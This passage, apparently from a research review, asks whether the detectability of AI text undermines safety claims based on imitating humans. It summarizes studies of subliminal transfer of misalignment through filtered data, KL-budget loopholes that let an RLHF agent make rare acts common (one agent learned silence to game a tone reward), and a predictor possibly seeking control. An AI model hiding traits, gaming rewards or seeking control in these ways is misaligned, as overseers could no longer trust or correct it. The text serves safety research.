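| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

For most traits, the classifiers kept between about half and two thirds of their advantage over the baseline, but for age they lost nearly all of it. The new errors were also skewed. After rewriting, the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats, and tended to judge writers older and less empathic than they were.

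Some of the drop may come from the classifiers, which were trained only on original texts. Classifiers trained on rewritten texts might recover part of it. Sourati and colleagues also checked individual links between words and traits. The difference between men and women in their use of negative emotion words shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations, while the correlation between neuroticism and the use of these words stayed at about 0.2. Some of the links they count as lost hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

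People had already decided what the texts would say, so these results do not show that a model would decide differently from a person. They are still a reason not to treat differences in style as harmless by definition. For example, a rewrite may remove wording that someone relies on when reading a patient's messages for signs of depression.

### Behaviour that the text does not reveal

Two models can also write text that looks the same and still behave differently. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with subliminal learning, their name for a trait passing from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. In their experiment, summarized in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student",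 another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary English. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. Students trained on 10,000 paraphrases by a teacher told to love dolphins named dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher with no such instruction. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl result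 could have been due to chance.

The effect was about as strong when the sentences contradicted the teacher's preference. A dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and its student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often. Training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same statements had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins were not the cause.

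The two teachers' paraphrases must have had different distributions. A student's answer is a random function of its training data, so by the data-processing inequality, a 19-point difference in answers requires a TV of at least about 0.19 between the two collections of 10,000 texts, assuming the difference would recur with newly generated collections. But small differences between independent texts add up, so an average TV of about 0.00002 per paraphrase could be enough. A detector that read one paraphrase at a time might therefore do practically no better than guessing, even though the students' preferences clearly differed.

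Subliminal learning seems to be fragile, at least in openly available models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning shortcut that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Traits transferred best at intermediate ranks and did not transfer when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on using the same system prompt as in training. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the explanation covers GPT-4.1 nano.

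Transfer of traits between different models is also uncertain. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models through numbers. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary-language text carried a trait between different architectures.

### Traces inside the model

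A difference that is hard to find in a model's text may be easier to find in its activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as to treat false claims about baking as true or to give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

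They interpreted this average difference in two ways. First, they converted it into the tokens it most resembled, which for the baking model included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "science". Second, they added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerated what the fine-tuning had taught. With this addition, the model trained on financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

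Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. When it also had five test prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. One of the 33 models was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, and the agent identified this preference from the activations without chatting with the model.

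The method needs access to both versions of a model. The traces also seem to come from the narrowness of the training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents usually failed, and the broad training that produces an assistant left few or no traces. So a readable trace is good evidence that fine-tuning changed something, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

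### Tests that would separate style from behaviour

One test is to rewrite all the texts in the same style and then train a new classifier on them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, did this with responses from five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not with human writing. GPT-4o mini rewrote every response, and the classifier predicted which model had written the original. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

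| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Translation replaces nearly every English word, so favorite words can't explain most of the 91.8% accuracy. The order of the points, the amount of detail and the use of lists could all survive translation. Summarizing each response in one paragraph removes much of that, and accuracy falls to 58%, which is still well above chance. The models must therefore have differed partly in what they told the user. But English word choice alone was also very informative. A classifier was still 88.9% accurate after punctuation was removed and the words of each response were shuffled. Wording and content can evidently carry the same information, so these accuracies don't show how much of the difference belongs to each.

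The same procedure would work for human and machine texts if one model rewrote both. Any accuracy above chance would give a lower bound on the TV between the originals, because rewriting cannot create a difference that was not there. The accuracy would be a less reliable measure of the difference in content, because the rewriter may keep some style and drop some facts.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tried a milder version on fiction by having Gemini remove clichés, redundant exposition and overwrought passages from 278 of its own stories. A classifier based on narrative choices scored a macro-F1 of 95.5% with the original stories and 93.9% with the edited ones. Gemini was editing its own writing and changed only selected passages, so much of the style probably remained.

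*StoryScope* mainly compares storytelling choices instead of prose. Russell and colleagues took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. A classifier distinguished human from machine stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2% without the 47 questions related to style, and 85.8% with only the 39 questions devoted to style. Classifiers trained on the text itself scored at least 99.7%, so the answers did not capture every difference.

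| Narrative choice | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

Each row alone gives a lower bound on TV of 0.21 to 0.25. These are differences in what happens in a story and how it is told, and replacing a few words would not remove them. The study may exaggerate them, however. The model that answered the questions read the full prose, so style could have influenced its answers. The human stories had also been good enough for an editor to publish, while the machine stories came from a short premise, which may encourage a tidy plot. A preference for tidy plots is also weak evidence of what a model would do with someone's money or computer.

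Questions with fixed options avoid the influence of prose, and their answers can be compared without a classifier. Sourati and colleagues cite studies that gave models personality and values questionnaires and found that the answers did not reproduce the variety among people. *AgentProv* extends the idea to actions by comparing tool choices, but it compares AI agents with one another, not with people.

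A third approach is to check whether detectability predicts behaviour across models. If the two had a common source, the models that are easiest to detect should also behave least like people. Pagan and colleagues' study comes close to testing this, and its results do not fit the pattern well. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the harder models to detect, but also among those that differed from people in the most categories of topic and tone. But those categories are based on word counts, so they measure what the replies were about, not what a model would do. Nine models are also too few for a firm answer, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and models from the same family are not independent.

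Even a strong correlation could mislead, because post-training changes both style and behaviour. Researchers could avoid this problem by removing the detectable style from a single model, as Anand and colleagues did, and asking it the same fixed-choice questions before and after. If detection fell sharply and the answers stayed the same, the style would be separable from at least those choices.

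## What does reliable detection mean for safety claims based on imitation?

An imitation-based safety claim is an argument that an AI system is safe because it behaves as humans would. Reliable detection defeats some of these claims and barely affects others, because they depend on different kinds of similarity to humans. Some require the system to produce texts with nearly the same probabilities as humans do, while others require only that acts rare among humans stay rare in the system. A claim may also concern how the system reasons, which its writing may not reveal.

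### What closeness implies about rare acts

Total variation distance (TV) limits how much more often a model can do something than people do. For any event E, such as a reply that deliberately deceives the user,

$$M(E) \le H(E) + \mathrm{TV}.$$

This follows directly from the definition of TV. It is a weak limit for rare events, because it adds the same amount to the human probability however small that probability is. A limit on the ratio of probabilities is much stronger. If no text is more than c times as probable from the model as from people, then adding up the texts in E gives

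$$M(E) \le c\,H(E).$$

Suppose people commit a disastrous act in one run out of a billion. The table shows how often a model could commit the act under three conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy of the best detector | Highest possible frequency of the act |
|---|---|---|
| TV is 0.98 | 99% | 98% of runs |
| TV is 0.01 | 50.5% | 1% of runs |
| No text is more than 10 times as probable as from people | up to 95% | 1 run in 100 million |

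The best detectors imply a TV of about 0.98 for deployed assistants, and at that value the bound rules out almost nothing. A model with a TV of 0.01 is practically undetectable, but it could still cause a catastrophe in one run out of a hundred. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 independent runs is 63%. A model with a ratio limit of 10 can have a TV as high as 1 − 1/10, or 0.9, so it may be easy to detect, but it would commit the disastrous act very rarely.

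Sampling can confirm that an act is this rare only if the sample is enormous. If an act has probability p per text, the chance that n independent texts contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A clean sample of n texts is therefore compatible with any probability up to about 3/n. After 10,000 clean texts, the act could still occur in up to 0.03% of texts, and lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three billion clean texts. A better detector does not help, because the model's other texts may be exactly like human ones. Searching for prompts that provoke the act may find it much sooner, but this does not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

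### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, a quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution. The base distribution could be the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood.

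In MIRI's example of what can go wrong, an AI has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. Suppose that one in a million of the plans people would choose causes a crash, and that this plan also has the highest expected profit. A maximizer would choose it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% of human plans, so it would choose the plan once in 100,000 decisions, and a 0.01-quantilizer would choose it once in 10,000.

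The general guarantee is a ratio limit. If D is the base distribution and Q the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. For any cost that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}] = \sum_a Q(a)\,\text{cost}(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,\text{cost}(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[\text{cost}].$$

The designer does not need to know the costs. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves higher expected utility.

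A quantilizer is meant to differ from people. Its TV from the base distribution is 1 − q, so the best detector could recognize a 0.1-quantilizer's choices with 95% accuracy even though the guarantee holds in full. Only the base distribution has to be close to human behaviour, but a small error there can be serious. If the base distribution assigns probability δ to acts no person would take, and those acts score highest, the quantilizer chooses them with probability δ/q. With δ = 0.01, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose them 10% of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer every time.

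The ratio can also grow over a series of decisions. Six separate choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as it would be under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary human actions tend to have very good or very bad results. In the second case, the expected harm from the human baseline is already high, so a limit of ten times that harm gives little protection.

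Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can underestimate an action's true value. Without that limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Carey then trained quantilizers on human play in three simple games, each with a score that rewarded the wrong thing. In pinball, for example, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

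In all three games, the quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the score. They clearly outperformed plain imitation in only one game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee did not strictly apply, because the programs learned from a sample of human play and only approximated the true quantilizer.

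A human base can also make a quantilizer useless. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on combining a score with closeness to human behaviour, gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles but cannot do so the way a person does. Its imitation of a person will rarely solve a puzzle, so a quantilizer built on that imitation will rarely solve one either, unless q is tiny.

### An imitator that asks for help

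*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator whose guarantee covers rare events. The imitator learns while it acts and hands some decisions to the demonstrator, the person it is imitating.

The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses, and updates their weights as it watches. At each step it keeps the leading hypotheses and drops those whose weight is too small, according to a threshold α. For each possible action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives. Suppose that three hypotheses remain:

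| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuse | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The imitator approves with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the demonstrator to decide.

If one of the remaining hypotheses is correct, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Counting the decisions it hands over, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be from the demonstrator, where θ is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the correct hypothesis is never dropped, where w is its starting weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks less and less often.

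Small excesses could still add up over a long run, so they prove a separate limit on the probability of events that unfold over many steps. As such an event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero, its probability under the imitator does too, though far more slowly. They argue that this matters because society already keeps devastating events very unlikely. A rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%, though both are changes of about one percentage point and count about the same in total variation distance.

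The limit this theorem gives is too weak for practical use. In the paper's toy example, an imitator learns to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. With that example's settings and equal starting weights, the limit on the probability of an event over the full 32,768 steps is below 100% only if the demonstrator's own probability of that event is below 1 in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹. The program did much better than the limit guarantees. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left.

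The guarantee also assumes that one of the imitator's hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often unrealistic and suggest that a close approximation might be enough.

### Cognitive Emulation

*Cognitive Emulation*, a 2023 proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, is about how a system reaches its answers. Conjecture wanted its systems to succeed at any task for the same reasons people do. Their reasoning steps should match human ones, but they would not need to simulate neurons. Conjecture also wanted developers to keep track of every part they do not understand and use as few such parts as possible.

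Conjecture argues that we have long experience of how human thinking fails, and that laws and institutions are designed for human levels of ability. A system that stayed within those levels and failed in familiar ways would fit these safeguards. Conjecture does not claim that people are inherently safe.

Conjecture suggests a test in which its systems replace the people in any scheme without breaking it or drastically changing how it behaves. A system could pass this test even if readers could tell its messages from a person's, as long as the scheme worked the same way. Phrasing could matter indirectly, for example if other people in the scheme trusted or ignored a message because of it. A system could also write exactly like a person and fail Conjecture's requirements because nobody understood how it worked.

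The original proposal gives almost no technical detail. Conjecture says this is because other developers are racing to build powerful systems. Several readers asked for a concrete research plan, and one objected that institutions run by people often do not behave safely. Conjecture's later page on Cognitive Emulation describes building systems from components and using language models sparingly. That would make the system's steps easier to inspect, though a component containing a language model could still be as hard to understand as any other language model.

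### The argument from detection

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) base a safety claim on indistinguishability from humans. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they had it. A program that did both would be a very poor and easily recognizable imitation of a person. They conclude that an advanced program trained to imitate people is very unlikely to do both, because it should imitate them well.

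Detectors reliably tell the text of deployed assistants from human text. These assistants therefore do not sample from the distribution of human text, and any guarantee that assumes they do cannot apply to them. This argument is sound, but it does not establish that the assistants are dangerous. Nor does it refute Cohen and Hutter, whose reasoning is about systems trained purely to imitate. That reasoning does not carry over to today's assistants, which are post-trained for other goals.

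The step from good imitation to safety has a separate weakness. A system could imitate people extremely well by every practical test and still cause a catastrophe in one run out of a million. We can also learn little from human history about what people would do with abilities no one has had. Cohen and Hutter can fairly reply that training pushes the system towards human behaviour in rare cases too. The strength of that push depends on how training penalizes rare errors.

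Detection is weaker evidence against a claim that needs only a ratio limit. Pangram 4.1 flagged 97% of machine texts and none of 9,687 human ones, so it probably flags fewer than 3 in 9,687 human texts of that kind, or 0.03%. The flagged texts are therefore, as a group, more than 3,000 times as probable from the models as from people. This rules out a ratio limit of 10 or 100. If people would perform an act with a probability of one in a billion, a limit of about 3,000 would still keep the model's probability below one in 300,000, but the detector's results give only a minimum for the ratio.

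The differences that a detector finds may have nothing to do with dangerous actions, since two sources can differ completely in wording and still make the same choices. But anyone who defends a safety claim this way is no longer relying on the imitation of human text. They need evidence about the choices themselves, and the 3/n limit applies to that evidence too. If a model made 10,000 test decisions and none were dangerous, the true rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 300 dangerous decisions a day for a system that makes a million a day.

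Another reply is that base models are much closer to human writing than assistants are. Pangram flags few of their texts, but classifiers trained on base-model text put TV at 0.78 or more. Even a TV of 0.01 would not rule out rare acts, and pretraining gives only weak protection against them. Suppose a model matched people exactly except that 1% of its texts were ones no person would write. KL(H‖M), the divergence that pretraining reduces, would be −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per text. Under the revised scaling formula, Chinchilla's divergence is 78 nats over 500 tokens, so an extra 0.01 would be hard to notice. KL(M‖H), the divergence in the other direction, would be infinite. The guarantee for the imitator that asks for help is in this second direction, which penalizes acts that only the machine would commit.

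A base model also imitates everyone whose writing is in its training data, including liars, criminals and fiction writers voicing villains. The theorems about imitation assume that the designer trusts the demonstrator to avoid the outcome in question, so they would not apply even to a model that perfectly imitated all the text on the web.

Closeness to human behavior can even be the wrong target when exact imitation is impossible. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. The robot with the lowest KL divergence from the person always knocks the blocks over, because the person never stacks them slowly.

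By total variation distance, constant failure is tied for the hardest behaviour to distinguish from the person's, though Christiano describes it as the hardest. A robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails the other 5% is the same distance from the person, 0.95, as one that always fails. We could not use a detector to determine which robot is the better imitation in the sense that matters to its owner.

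### Why a KL penalty may not keep an assistant safe

Even if the model that RLHF starts from imitates people, the KL penalty may not pass that model's safety on to the assistant. The penalty is on KL(assistant‖starting model), which becomes infinite if the assistant does anything the starting model would never do, but it is surprisingly weak for acts the starting model would do only rarely.

KL divergence is an average, so an assistant can afford a very large increase in the probability of one act. If the starting model commits an act with probability b, an assistant that commits it with probability p must have a divergence of at least

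$$p\ln\frac{p}{b} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}.$$

If an act originally has a probability of one in a billion, a limit of 10 nats on the divergence lets the assistant commit it slightly more than half the time, and a limit of 1 nat lets it do so about 6% of the time. If the same 10 nats limited the largest log-ratio for any single text instead of the average, the act's probability could not exceed about one in 45,000. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places both rules in one family of distances. A penalty on the average log-ratio leads to the usual RLHF solution, while a penalty on the largest leads to a quantilizer, and only the quantilizer keeps every action's probability close to its original level.

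*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on total variation distance (TV) would be worse. Under such a limit, the best way to gain reward is to move probability only to the acts with the highest expected reward, however unlikely they were at the start. If those acts are harmful, even starting from a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person does not help.

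They are mainly concerned about starting models that imitate people imperfectly. Suppose that a trusted person never does something, the imitator does it 1% of the time, and the assistant copies the imitator exactly. The person's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01 nats and the assistant's is zero, but the assistant's divergence from the person is infinite. So the assistant can diverge greatly from the person even when both diverge little from the imitator.

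They argue that even an ideal imitator cannot avoid errors of this kind in unfamiliar situations. Their imitator assigns weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight for shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some simple event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Past data cannot lower its weight relative to the ordinary hypothesis, because both predict the same behaviour until the event occurs. If the exception takes 30 extra bits to describe, the imitator must give it at least about a billionth of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis.

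An assistant can then wait for the event and act on the exception. This adds at most about 30 bits (21 nats) of divergence, however long the assistant continues. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

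They tested part of this argument with Mixtral 8x7B, a base model. One copy played a student in a written conversation. The agent they trained played the teacher and received a reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its nats at the start to establish the silence. Continuing it took few more, because Mixtral assigns high probability to the continuation of a pattern. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less successfully. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat version in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat version in 89%.

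With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates humans.

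The experiment tests only part of the theory. The theory predicts that strategies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple, but silence was simple for unrelated reasons. A silent teacher is also unhelpful rather than dangerous, and anyone reading the conversation could tell something was wrong. The theorem shows that a harmful strategy exists within the budget, not that training would find it. It also concerns an ideal imitator that no one can build. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues reply that if extremely careful and open-minded reasoning has this problem, real systems may run into it as they improve.

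The proposed solution is to use the imitator that asks for help as the starting model. As long as the correct hypothesis stays on its list, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does, so a limit on divergence from it is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. The proposal is untested because nobody knows how to build a good practical approximation. The assistant would also have to stop and ask at times, and staying close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people. The limit rules out acts the trusted person would never commit, but because it applies to an average, a limit of 10 nats could still make a one-in-a-billion act common.

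### Does a predictor of human text think like a human?

A defender of Cognitive Emulation can fairly reply to the argument from detection that the claim concerns reasoning, while a detector examines only prose. But then passing a detector would be no evidence for the claim either. There is also an argument that training on human text gives little reason to expect human-like reasoning.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "10403, 101, 103" only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that has just read "10403" must factor it to predict what comes next, and it will fail if the primes are large enough.

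Human mistakes are another example. A person makes an error without trying, but predicting it requires enough information about the person to tell which error is coming. Playing a character who makes mistakes does not show that an actor makes them too. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is different from being human, and harder, so it would be surprising if models did it by thinking as humans do.

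Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected most strongly to this last step. One pointed out that human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, a task that has no upper limit on difficulty either. This reader argued that a task's difficulty in principle therefore does not show how a system of limited size will perform it, and that any difference in thinking comes from what brains and models have to predict and how they are built. Yudkowsky replied that he wrote the essay to answer people who thought that models trained on human text could never become more capable than the people who wrote it, and that he did not mean to rank the two tasks when both are performed perfectly.

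The clarified argument is convincing about ability, but it leaves open how models reason. The list of primes also shows that detection reveals little about this. A detector could multiply the factors a model gives and catch one that cannot factor large numbers, but this would show only that the model lacks an ability. If a model predicted human text perfectly, its samples would have exactly the human distribution, and no detector could do better than guessing. Even then, the model might have produced them by calculations unlike any that people perform.

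A system that reasons unlike a person is not necessarily dangerous. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a very good predictor might contain a part that decides what to think about, and that this part might try to gain control of the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would never have seen its choices affect anything outside the prediction being computed. The simplest explanation of its experience would be that its choices affect only that computation, so it would have no reason to try to influence anything else. This argument applies even if the predictor doesn't think like a person, but it assumes that the system was trained only to predict. It is less reassuring about an assistant that was also rewarded in training for what its actions achieve in the outside world.
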